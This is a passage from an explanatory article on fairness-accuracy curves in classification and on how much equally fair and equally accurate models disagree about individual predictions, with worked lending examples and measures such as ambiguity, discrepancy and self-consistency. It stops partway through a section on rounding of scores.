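# Fairness-accuracy curves and the stability of individual predictions

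## What does a fairness-accuracy curve show?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes. Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail, and these uses are the most disputed. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such models treat groups of people equally, and how to change them when they do not. The field grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that it was fair. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) attribute the dispute to a disagreement over which measure of fairness was right.

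Researchers usually compare models with a fairness-accuracy curve, also called a frontier, whichever fairness measure they prefer. The curve plots the best accuracy that models reach at each size of the gap between groups, so anyone choosing a model can see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a smaller gap.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a lender trains a model on the records of past borrowers. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, meant to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay, and the lender accepts everyone who scores above a threshold, such as 0.5. Raising the threshold excludes more people who would default, but also more who would repay. To test the model, the lender runs it on 200 other borrowers whose outcomes it knows, 100 from group A and 100 from group B.

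| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model accepts | 48 | 26 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 12 | 14 |
| Defaulted, model accepts | 8 | 6 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 32 | 54 |
| Acceptance rate | 56% | 32% |
| True positive rate (share of repayers accepted) | 48/60 = 0.80 | 26/40 = 0.65 |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters accepted) | 8/40 = 0.20 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | 80% | 80% |

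Group fairness means equality between groups in some average of this kind, and the verdict on the lender depends heavily on which average one picks. Overall accuracy equality requires the same accuracy in every group, and the model has it exactly. Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, requires the same acceptance rate, and the model misses it by 24 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The equalized odds gap is the average of the two differences:

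equalized odds gap = ½ × ( |TPR of A − TPR of B| + |FPR of A − FPR of B| )

For the lender that comes to ½ × (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.125.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* to replace statistical parity, which they criticized for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy statistical parity by accepting good risks from one group and bad risks from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Second, statistical parity rules out even a perfect model whenever the groups repay at different rates. A lender with perfect foresight would accept 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, which leaves a 20-point gap in acceptance rates and an equalized odds gap of zero.

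In this example, no useful model can give the two groups both equal error rates and equal acceptance rates. If the groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the lender accepts 0.6t + 0.4f of group A and 0.4t + 0.6f of group B. Those shares are equal only when t equals f, which means the lender accepts defaulters as readily as repayers. Each curve uses one fairness measure, so a model that looks good on one curve can look poor on another.

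Papers also compute the gap differently, so a reader has to convert gaps to the same scale before comparing them across papers. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, add the two differences in error rates instead of averaging them, which would give the lender a gap of 0.25. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, take the largest difference between any one group's rate and the overall rate, which would give 0.09. US employment guidelines use a ratio, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The lender's ratio is 32/56, or 57%.

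### Where an intervention acts

A fairness intervention changes a model's data, training or outputs to shrink a gap between groups. The model before the intervention is called the base model. AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit that Bellamy and colleagues built at IBM, sorts interventions by what the user can change. A user who controls the training data can pre-process it, and one who controls the learning procedure can build fairness into it (in-processing). Often the user can do neither. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that a vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or supply predictions without showing how it made them. That leaves post-processing, which adjusts the outputs of a finished model.

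Learned fair representations are a form of pre-processing. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) replace each person's data with a set of probabilities, one for each of several "prototypes", which are reference points among the data. Training positions the prototypes so that both groups map to each one equally often on average, while the probabilities still carry enough information to reconstruct the rest of the person's data and predict the outcome.

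Two of the best-known methods work during training. Exponentiated gradient reduction, from Agarwal and colleagues, trains the same kind of model repeatedly, and between rounds it increases the penalty for decisions that widen the gap. It returns a probability distribution over the models from those rounds and draws one at random for each prediction. Adversarial debiasing, described in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), trains a predictor alongside a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict a person's group from the predictor's output. Each update adjusts the predictor to reduce its own error and increase the adversary's, so that, if training converges, the output no longer reveals the person's group.

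Post-processing methods adjust a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Reject option classification changes decisions only within a band around the threshold, where the model is least certain. Everyone in the band from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision, and everyone from the other group gets the unfavourable one. Equalized-odds post-processing, from Hardt and colleagues, gives each group its own threshold so that the error rates match. If one threshold per group cannot achieve that, a group can have two, and a weighted coin flip decides for people whose scores fall between them.

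### Drawing the curve

Most interventions have a setting for their strength. Zemel and colleagues put separate weights on parity, faithfulness to the original data and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues use a factor that sets how strongly the predictor is trained against the adversary. The setting in exponentiated gradient reduction is the allowed gap, so this method is the easiest to follow.

The user sets a limit on how far any group's rate may be from the overall rate, and asks for the lowest error within that limit. If the limit for acceptance rates is 0.05, one group can be 0.05 above the overall rate and another 0.05 below it, so the two can differ by 0.10, twice the limit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on bias mitigation methods, gives the same factor of two.

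Agarwal and colleagues solve the problem as a game between two players. One player picks a classifier, and the other sets a penalty on each limit that the classifier breaks. For example, if the lender wants statistical parity and the first models accept too many people from group A, the penalties raise the training loss for accepting applicants from A and lower it for accepting applicants from B. The next model trains on the adjusted loss. Over many rounds, the average of the first player's choices approaches an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy. The method returns that average as a randomised classifier. For a lender who does not want random decisions, a variant in the same paper tries a grid of fixed penalties and returns one ordinary model. The original method handles two classes, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026)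 extends it to more.

Each run of the procedure at a given setting produces one classifier, which gives one point on the plot. To get a curve, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the procedure with allowed gaps from 0.001 to 0.1 and measured each classifier's error and remaining gap on a held-out quarter of the data.

Suppose the lender does the same and ends up with five models:

| Model | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
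|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.125 | 80% |
| Weak setting | 0.09 | 79.5% |
| Medium setting | 0.06 | 77.5% |
| Strong setting | 0.05 | 79% |
| Strongest setting | 0.01 | 76% |

The curve leaves out the medium setting because the strong setting has both a smaller gap and higher accuracy. The other four models make up the curve, since no model beats any of them on both measures. Randomising between models can fill in the curve between these four points. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between two models for each applicant, the expected accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies, and the gap is at most the average of their gaps.

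The curve shows the lender how much accuracy it loses by reducing the gap. Cutting the gap from 0.125 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by one percentage point, or two more wrong decisions among the 200 borrowers. Going on to 0.01 lowers it by another three points. Narla calls the difference between the base model's accuracy and the constrained model's the "accuracy cost", and reports it because removing a disparity with almost no loss of accuracy is different from removing it with a large loss. The lender still has to decide how far to reduce the gap. Many researchers treat a statistical parity gap below 0.1 as acceptable, but this convention has no legal force.

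Researchers also use curves to choose between methods, and this is probably the main use of curves in research. Agarwal and colleagues compared the curve for their reduction with the results of equalized-odds post-processing and two ways of altering the training data, using records of US incomes, COMPAS defendants, law graduates and Dutch workers. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the Dutch data were the main exception. Post-processing brought the gap down to about zero but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at a similar gap. Reweighting the training examples gave points on the frontier but often left a substantial gap. The reduction matched or beat the other methods nearly everywhere, and it could reach any point along the curve.

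Bellamy and colleagues based practical advice on plots of the same kind. On US census data, with race as the protected attribute, reject option classification shrank the gaps considerably but lost a good deal of accuracy, while reweighting shrank them with little loss of accuracy. They therefore suggested reweighting for users who can modify the data. For those who have only a finished model, they suggested reject option classification but warned that this method is "brittle".

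The format caught on because it can plot a neural network and a set of adjusted thresholds on the same two axes, regardless of how they work internally. It also needs only each person's group, the true outcome and the model's decision. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and defend them on practical grounds, because outsiders often cannot inspect a commercial score or the data behind it.

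### Many models at one point

Training usually involves chance, so one setting can produce different models, not just the single model assumed so far. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, grows each tree on a random sample of the data, and a neural network starts from random weights. The computer generates these random values from a starting number called the random seed. With the same data and code, reusing the seed normally reproduces the same model, but changing it can produce a different one.

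The randomness can enter by accident after the base models are trained. Narla fixed the seed of every base model and still got different results from identical runs. The cause was an unset seed in a routine from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, that applies group thresholds and decides some cases at random. Once Narla passed a seed to all 22 calls to that routine, repeated runs agreed on every metric.

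In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues deliberately train ten base models that differ only in the seed. They apply an intervention to each, which produces a cloud of points instead of the single point from one run. They then divide the plot into an eight-by-eight grid and compare the models within each cell. These are competing models, which do the same task with about the same accuracy and, in this case, about the same fairness.

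Ten seeds give only a sample of the possibilities. The full collection is the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Long and colleagues write it as

R = { h in H : loss(h) ≤ ε }

where H is the family of models under consideration (all decision trees of a certain size, for example), loss(h) is the average error of model h on the data, and ε is the highest error the user will put up with. Setting ε to the best achievable error plus the tolerance gives the definition in words. Retraining with new seeds, and keeping the models that stay under ε, draws members from this set. It may also contain models that no seed would ever produce.

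A fairness-accuracy curve can't distinguish between models with the same accuracy and the same fairness gap, even if they accept different numbers of people. Krco and colleagues illustrate this with two corrected versions of a biased model. One version rejects a man whom the biased model accepted, and the other accepts a woman whom the biased model rejected. Both have the same accuracy and fairness score, but one accepts a third of the applicants and the other accepts two-thirds.

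The same number of acceptances can go to different people. Each point on the lender's plot is an average over people, which the lender can compute from the eight counts at the top of the first table, with sampling error because it tested only 200 borrowers. Of the 40 people in group B who repaid, the model accepts 26 and refuses 14. A second model could accept those 14 and 12 of the original 26, and refuse the remaining 14. Twenty-eight people would then get the opposite decision, but all eight counts would stay the same, so the two models would sit at the same point on the curve.

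## How much can equally fair and equally accurate models disagree about individuals?

The lender's two models gave opposite decisions for 28 of 200 borrowers, all of whom had repaid and were in group B. Two models with no gap between the groups can disagree about far more people.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 50 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants, and models 1 and 2 each accept 40 of the qualified and 10 of the unqualified applicants in each group. Both models then accept half of each group, with a true positive rate of 0.80, a false positive rate of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.80. They satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and overall accuracy equality exactly, so they share a point on a fairness-accuracy curve drawn with any of those fairness measures.

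These counts leave open who the accepted people are. Model 1 wrongly refuses 10 qualified people in group A. If model 2 refuses the same 10, the models agree about every qualified person in that group, but if it refuses 10 others, they disagree about 20 of the 50. The same goes for the 10 unqualified people whom each model wrongly accepts, and for group B. Over all 200 people, the possibilities look like this:

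| How far the errors overlap | Both models wrong | Only one wrong | Both right | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 40 | 0 | 160 | 0% |
| By half | 20 | 40 | 140 | 20% |
| As much as chance would produce | 8 | 64 | 128 | 32% |
| Not at all | 0 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

The chance row gives the average result if each model's errors fell at random within each cell. A cell is one combination of group and true label, such as the qualified people in group A.

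### The limit for two models

When there are only two possible decisions, two models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2 × (share of people about whom both are wrong)

Two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ can therefore disagree about at most e₁ + e₂ of the people, and they reach this limit when they share no errors. (If the error rates add up to more than 100%, the models must share some errors, and the limit is lower.) Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, derived the same limit for the best available model and a competitor. If the best model has error rate R and the competitor's is at most R + ε, they can disagree about at most 2R + ε of the people. The limit is much higher for harder tasks. With a small ε, it is about 10% when the best model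 has 5% error and about 60% when it has 30% error.

Perfect equalized odds does not necessarily lower the limit on disagreement. The lender's base model also had 80% accuracy, but its equalized odds gap was 0.125. It made 12, 14, 8 and 6 errors in its four cells. Each count is less than half the people in the cell, so a second model with the same counts could make all 40 of its errors on different people. The two models would then disagree about 80 of the 200 borrowers, or 40%, the same share as for the two models with no gap.

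This is because equalized odds restricts how many errors a model makes in each cell, but not which people those errors affect. The limit on disagreement would fall only if the constraint pushed the error rate in some cell above one half. For example, if two models each refuse 60% of the qualified people in a group, at least 20% of those people must be refused by both.

### Measuring disagreement in a larger set

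A lender rarely has just two candidate models. Researchers use several measures of disagreement for larger sets, and these can rank the same sets differently.

Marx and colleagues introduced two of them. They start from a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy, and compare it with every model in the Rashomon set R around it:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[ h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ]

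discrepancy = max over h in R of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is the data on person i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one model in the set, which may be a different model for each person. Marx and colleagues interpret it as the share of people who could contest their prediction because it depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced the deployed model with a single other model from the set, so it can never exceed ambiguity.

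Long and colleagues drop the baseline, because with ten models trained from ten seeds there is no reason to choose one over the others. They count a person as ambiguous if any two models in the set give that person opposite decisions. This gives the same number as the definition with a baseline whenever the baseline belongs to the set, because if two models disagree about a person, one of them must also disagree with the baseline.

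Both measures compare models' decisions but not their scores. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun built an example with 400 data points and two models that make the same yes-or-no prediction for every point. For one point, the baseline estimates a risk of 9.3% and the competing model estimates 40%. Ambiguity is zero, but a bank that sets interest rates by risk, or a doctor choosing a treatment, might act very differently on the two estimates. Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore count a conflict whenever a competing model changes a person's score by at least a chosen amount. They also report each person's viable prediction range, from the lowest to the highest score that any competing model gives.

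That range depends entirely on the two most extreme models. Score spread, which Long and colleagues use, takes all of them into account. It is the standard deviation of one person's scores across m models:

s(x) = √( Σⱼ ( hⱼ(x) − h̄(x) )² / (m − 1) )

where hⱼ(x) is the score from model j and h̄(x) is the average score. To describe a whole population, they plot the cumulative distribution of the spread:

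F(t) = share of people whose score spread is at most t

If F(0.1) = 0.8, for instance, 80% of people have a spread of 0.1 or less. The plot can show a minority with very unstable scores that an average could hide. In that case, the curve rises steeply at first and then climbs slowly to 100%.

If the spread of a person's scores across models is large enough, some of the models' decisions must conflict. Long and colleagues give the example of a spread of 0.5, which is possible only if some scores fall below the threshold of 0.5 and others above it. With ten models, any spread above about 0.26 is enough, because ten scores in the same half of the scale cannot have a larger spread. Decisions can also conflict when the spread is small, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite decisions.

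Self-consistency returns to decisions but takes account of how evenly the models split. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models from the same learning process agree about a person. If B models produce B₀ refusals and B₁ acceptances for that person, the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2 B₀ B₁ / ( B(B − 1) )

Cooper and colleagues' measure is one minus the fraction of model pairs that conflict on a person. It equals 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly, or slightly less with a finite number of models (0.495 for 100 models). When the models split evenly on a person, Cooper and colleagues consider the decision effectively arbitrary, because picking one of the models to deploy amounts to tossing a coin. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI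 Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar figure for each person, called the conflict ratio.

### Where the models come from

All of these measures need a set of models, and there are three common ways to get one. The choice affects what the resulting number means, even when two papers use the same formula.

Marx and colleagues search the Rashomon set directly. To compute ambiguity, they find, for each person, the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's decision for that person. If its error is within the tolerance of the baseline's, the person counts as ambiguous. To compute discrepancy, they find the classifier within the tolerance that disagrees with the baseline most often. Each search is an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can prove that it has found the best solution or, if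 time runs out, return upper and lower bounds.

The result shows whether any acceptable model of this kind could have decided otherwise. It gives the same weight to a model that ordinary training would often produce and to one that nobody would find without looking for it. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that researchers have managed an exhaustive search for sparse decision trees and linear classifiers, but that finding the full set of acceptable models is infeasible for complex model types.

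The second way is to keep the data fixed and retrain with new seeds, as Long and colleagues do. This shows whether another run of the same code would have changed a decision. If training involves no randomness, every seed produces the same model, so retraining cannot detect any disagreement. The training method would then score a perfect 1 for self-consistency even if many different models fitted the data equally well, which Long and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

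The third way is to resample the data. Cooper and colleagues use the bootstrap, which makes a new training set by drawing records at random from the original, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The team typically trains 101 models this way and compares their predictions for the same test cases. This shows how much a decision depends on which past borrowers happened to be in the records. The models need not be equally accurate, because the aim is to describe everything the learning process can produce.

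An exact search can find much more disagreement than a convenient pool of models. On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point of error, Marx and colleagues used an exact search and found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. They then trained a more convenient pool of 1,100 logistic regressions that differed in how strongly they penalised large coefficients. In that pool, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy only 7%. They conclude that a convenient pool can reveal conflicts but should not be taken as proof that there are none.

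For the same reason, low disagreement across ten seeds does not contradict high disagreement found by a search. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) call the agreement among their own models "procedural" because it depends on how they trained those models. They distinguish it from the "existential" question of whether some acceptable model could flip a given person's prediction.

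The amount of disagreement also depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, only models that tie for the highest accuracy on the available data are included. Marx and colleagues argue that this is too strict, because a model that is slightly worse in training may do better once deployed. They suggest choosing the tolerance based on the uncertainty in the accuracy estimate. The lender tested its model on only 200 people, so it could hardly rule out another model for being one percentage point less accurate.

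### Five fair models that conflict about everyone

Long and colleagues prove that good accuracy and perfect group fairness place no limit on ambiguity. For any error limit ε up to one half and any number of models greater than 1/ε, there exist a data set and a set of that many models with 100% ambiguity, even though no model has an error above ε and every model satisfies statistical parity perfectly (or, in another version, overall accuracy equality).

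The proof builds the models explicitly, and the case of ε = 1/5 is small enough to write out. Take 20 people in two groups, with five qualified and five unqualified people in each, so that each of the four cells holds five people. Number the people in each cell from 1 to 5. Now define five models, where model 1 is wrong about person 1 in every cell and right about everyone else, model 2 is wrong about person 2 in every cell, and so on. For the qualified people in group A, the decisions are:

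| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | refuse | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Person 2 | accept | refuse | accept | accept | accept |
| Person 3 | accept | accept | refuse | accept | accept |
| Person 4 | accept | accept | accept | refuse | accept |
| Person 5 | accept | accept | accept | accept | refuse |

The qualified people in group B have the same table, and the unqualified people in both groups have it with "accept" and "refuse" swapped.

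Each model makes four errors among 20 people, so its error rate is 20%. In each group, it accepts four of the five qualified people and one of the five unqualified people, so it accepts half of each group and satisfies statistical parity exactly. It also satisfies overall accuracy equality and equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. Ambiguity is still 100%, because each of the 20 people gets one decision from one model and the opposite decision from the other four.

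That figure makes the disagreement sound worse than it is. Any two of the models disagree about two people in each cell, or eight of the 20 people overall, and agree about the other 12 (60%). Four of the five models are right about each person, so if the lender picked one at random, everyone would face the same 20% chance of a wrong decision.

The proposition shows that accuracy and group fairness cannot guarantee low ambiguity, but it does not show how often high ambiguity occurs in practice. The proof assigns the errors person by person, and perhaps nobody would train such models, but very simple models can behave in the same way. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 data points and two yes-or-no features, with 25 points for each of the four combinations. The true label is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations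 right, so the highest possible accuracy is 75%. Four classifiers reach it, each getting a different combination wrong. Any two of them disagree about half the points, and every point gets conflicting predictions from the four.

### What each measure exaggerates or misses

The same 20-person example also shows how the measures can diverge. In the set above, each of the five models makes one error in every cell, and the errors rotate through everyone. In a second set, each model still makes one error per cell, but the errors fall on only two people in each cell. Models 1, 2 and 3 are wrong about person 1, and models 4 and 5 are wrong about person 2. In a third set, all five models are wrong about person 1 in each cell.

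| | Rotating errors | Concentrated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of every model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gap between groups, for every model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Discrepancy | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Average self-consistency | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Lowest self-consistency of any person | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| People about whom most models are wrong | 0 | 4 | 4 |

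All 15 models would be at the same point on a fairness-accuracy curve. Ambiguity is two and a half times as high for rotating errors as for concentrated ones. Yet the least stable decisions are in the concentrated set, where the models split three to two on eight people. A 99-to-1 split adds as much to ambiguity as a 50-50 split, so ambiguity exaggerates how unstable the decision is for a person whom only one unusual model would refuse.

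Discrepancy is 40% for both sets, so it cannot distinguish them. It depends only on the model furthest from the baseline. In the concentrated set, models 1, 2 and 3 are identical, and so are models 4 and 5, so many swaps between models would change no predictions. Discrepancy would still be 40% if only one of the five models, rather than two, differed from the rest in this way.

Average self-consistency does reflect the difference, but it can also mislead. The concentrated set has the better average because the 12 people with perfectly stable decisions outweigh the eight without them. Finding those eight requires looking at the distribution of self-consistency across people, which Cooper and colleagues present.

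Score spread depends on how a model expresses its output. Suppose the five models with rotating errors output only 0 or 1. Every person then has a spread of 0.447, close to the maximum of 0.548 for five models. If the same models instead output 0.45 for a refusal and 0.55 for an acceptance, every decision stays the same but the spread drops to 0.045. This complicates comparisons between methods because some interventions, including reject option classification, return only decisions, while others return probabilities. A higher spread after an intervention that returns only decisions could come partly from the change of format.

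None of the measures of disagreement detects shared errors. The five models are perfectly stable, and all are wrong about the same four people. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that models can agree and still be wrong, so a system that sends only contested cases to a human reviewer will miss such errors. Self-consistency does not depend on the true outcome. Cooper and colleagues see some advantage in this, because recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, but they also note that a learning process can be perfectly self-consistent and inaccurate.

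### Why ambiguity grows with the number of models

Adding a model to a set can create a new conflict about a person but can never remove an old one. Ambiguity therefore rises or stays level as the set grows. Suppose 1% of the models that a training process produces would refuse a certain applicant, and the other 99% would accept. In a random sample of m models, the chance that at least two conflict about this applicant is

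1 − 0.99ᵐ − 0.01ᵐ

The chance that the applicant counts as ambiguous is 2% with two models, 10% with ten and 63% with 100, and with enough models it is almost certain. The applicant's expected self-consistency is 98% however many models the researcher trains, because it depends on the proportion of models that give each decision, not on whether the sample includes one of the rare models that disagree.

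An ambiguity figure means little without the number of models used to compute it, and a comparison between two methods is valid only if their sets of models are the same size. In a complete search of the Rashomon set, the tolerance has a similar effect because a wider tolerance admits more models.

### How low can agreement go?

Ambiguity can reach 100% with only five models, but average agreement between models has a minimum that depends on their accuracy. Singh and Castillo derive this minimum for any finite set of K models. If r models are wrong about a person, the other K − r are right, so r × (K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. As r rises from zero towards K/2, each error adds fewer disagreeing pairs than the one before. For a fixed total number of errors, the models therefore disagree most when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people.

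Let μ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, which equals K times the average error rate, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Then

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [ μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ) ] / [ K(K − 1)/2 ]

The δ term is there because the number of models that are wrong about any one person must be a whole number. If μ is 0.4, the most even arrangement has one wrong model for 40% of people and none for the other 60%.

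Both worked examples reach the floor exactly. For the pair of models with 20% error, K = 2 and μ = δ = 0.4. The bracket is 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.4, there is one pair, and the floor is 0.6, which matches the 40% disagreement when the models share no errors. For the five models with rotating errors, μ = 1 and δ = 0. The bracket is 1 × 4 = 4, there are ten pairs, and the floor is again 0.6. Singh and Castillo call the bound tight because, for any K and any average error, some data set and set of models attain it, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

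An earlier bound by Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, covers sets in which every model has the same error L. Two models drawn at random disagree, on average, about at most 2L of people. At 20% error, that again means at least 60% agreement. The bound of Singh and Castillo gives the same number as long as K × L is at most 1, because up to that point the models can avoid sharing any errors. Here that means up to five models. Once there is a sixth, at least two models must be wrong about some of the same people, and the floor begins to rise:

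| Models, each with 20% error | Highest possible ambiguity | Lowest possible average self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.68 |

Requiring perfect fairness changes none of these numbers, because the first three rows require only models from the rotating set and the last two require only repeated copies of those models. As K grows, the floor approaches 1 − 2L(1 − L), or 0.68, which is the agreement we would see if each model independently had a 20% chance of being wrong about each person. Adding models makes the worst case look worse by one measure and slightly better by the other.

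The two papers also count pairs differently. Black and colleagues allow the same model to be drawn twice, which lowers expected disagreement because a model always agrees with itself. In their example, where each of k models is wrong about a different person, expected disagreement is 2L(1 − 1/k), which gives 32% for the five rotating models. Singh and Castillo compare only distinct models and would report 40% for the same set.

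A lender can calculate the floor on agreement before training any competing models. If its best model has 20% error and it tolerates one percentage point more, the average error in the set cannot exceed 21%, and two models from the set must agree on at least 58% of people on average. This is only a worst case. Among 78 models that Singh and Castillo trained to predict reoffending in Catalonia, two drawn at random agreed on 91% of people, far above the floor.

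Such a difference may arise partly because some outcomes are hard for any model to predict, so good models make many of the same errors. Black and colleagues prove a second bound that accounts for this. Let R be the error of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probability of each outcome, and suppose every person's probability differs from one half by more than c. Then expected disagreement is at most (L − R)/c. If L is 0.20, R is 0.18 and c is 0.2, the limit is 10%, compared with 40% from the error rate alone. But the lender does not know R or c. The bound is also useless for people whose outcomes are close to a coin toss, because c is then close to zero.

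Higher accuracy does not always bring more agreement. Black and colleagues also relate disagreement to variance, defined as how often a randomly drawn model departs from the majority decision. Expected disagreement lies between half and twice the variance. A more flexible type of model can fit the data better but depend more on chance differences in training, so its accuracy and variance both rise. The maximum possible disagreement falls as accuracy improves, but the actual disagreement may still increase.

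### One model or a set of models

An auditor can check equalized odds on a single model, but measuring ambiguity requires comparing the decisions of at least two models for each person. Long and colleagues call overall accuracy equality a "local" property, verified for each classifier separately, and ambiguity a "global" property of the collection of classifiers.

Testing more models for fairness does not show how much they disagree about individuals. An auditor who recorded the accuracy and the gap of all five models in each of the three sets above would get three identical lists. Reducing each model's decisions to totals discards the information about disagreement, and no later calculation with the totals can recover it. A curve with hundreds of points has the same limitation, because each point comes from one model's totals.

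A fairness requirement can still shrink the set, but it may leave many models. Marx and colleagues tried to choose among the competing linear models for the COMPAS data by picking the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other defendants, but 102 models were also within one percentage point of the best on that criterion.

Models can also disagree more about one group than the other, even when each model treats the groups equally. Take the 20 people again, and suppose the five models make errors on the same people in group A but on different people in group B. Each model still has the same acceptance rate, error rates and accuracy in both groups. But the lender's choice of model affects no one in group A, while it can change the decision for anyone in group B. Marx and colleagues found a real imbalance of this kind among linear models that predict arrest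 for a violent crime, although they had not constrained those models to be fair. Models within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions to 72.9% of African American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

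## Do methods that equalize groups make individual predictions less stable?

Long and colleagues found that most of the fairness interventions they tested shrank the gap between groups but made many people's scores depend far more on the random seed. One might have expected more stable scores, because an intervention adds a requirement to training, and fewer models that meet it could mean more agreement among them. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict with this finding. One found fair models that mostly agree, and the other found an intervention that gives almost the same result on every run. Much of the contrast comes from what each team varied and how it measured disagreement.

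### The same ten seeds, before and after

Long and colleagues measured how much each person's score varied across their ten base models, then applied an intervention to each model and measured the variation again. The first measurement provides the baseline needed to tell whether the intervention added instability.

They did this on three data sets. ENEM contains scores from Brazil's national high school exam and students' answers to background questions, such as whether they own a computer. The team sampled 50,000 students and predicted whether each one's humanities score was above the median. One group was white and Asian students, and the other was everyone else. The team also used 14,509 records from HSLS, a survey that follows US high school students over several years, to predict whether a student's ninth-grade marks were above the median. The groups were white and non-white students.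 For Adult, which is drawn from the US census, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women.

The base models were random forests, logistic regressions and gradient boosting models, which add decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees. The interventions included exponentiated gradient reduction, reject option classification, equalized-odds post-processing and two newer methods. One of these, fair projection, replaces a trained classifier with the closest one that meets the fairness target. The other, called "leveraging", uses both labelled and unlabelled data to correct the classifier.

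On ENEM, the interventions cut the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But exponentiated gradient reduction and reject option classification both reduced score spread for the half of students with the most stable scores and sharply increased it for the other half.

The paper opens with a similar example, in which random forests predict student performance. The ten base forests mostly made the same predictions. After the intervention, predictions were consistent across seeds for about half of the students, but for about 20% they were comparable to a coin flip.

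Leveraging was the exception. On ENEM, its ten models gave the same prediction for about 90% of the students. With gradient boosting and logistic regression as base models, its score spread was about the same as before the intervention. With random forests, though, a minority of people had very unstable predictions under every method, including leveraging, and the least stable predictions had a score spread of 0.5.

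Long and colleagues compared exponentiated gradient models trained under strict and loose fairness limits, and found that individual predictions were about equally unstable in both. A lender who accepted a somewhat larger gap between groups would therefore not get more stable scores.

The loss of accuracy can't explain the increase either, because it raised the limit on disagreement between two models only from 66% to 68%.

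The random forests are the most informative of the three base models. The team used the default settings of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, for the other two. With those settings, logistic regression ignores the seed, and gradient boosting uses it only to choose between equally good splits. Ten such models trained on the same data should be nearly identical. Their spread starts close to zero, so almost any randomness in the intervention will raise it. Random forests depend on the seed even without the intervention, so an increase in their spread is less inevitable.

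### How much of the increase comes from rounding?

Part of the increase in score spread could come from the change in output format alone. In these experiments, the base models' scores followed a bell curve, while exponentiated gradient reduction gave most people a score close to 0 or 1. The reject option classification and leveraging methods output only 0 or 1.

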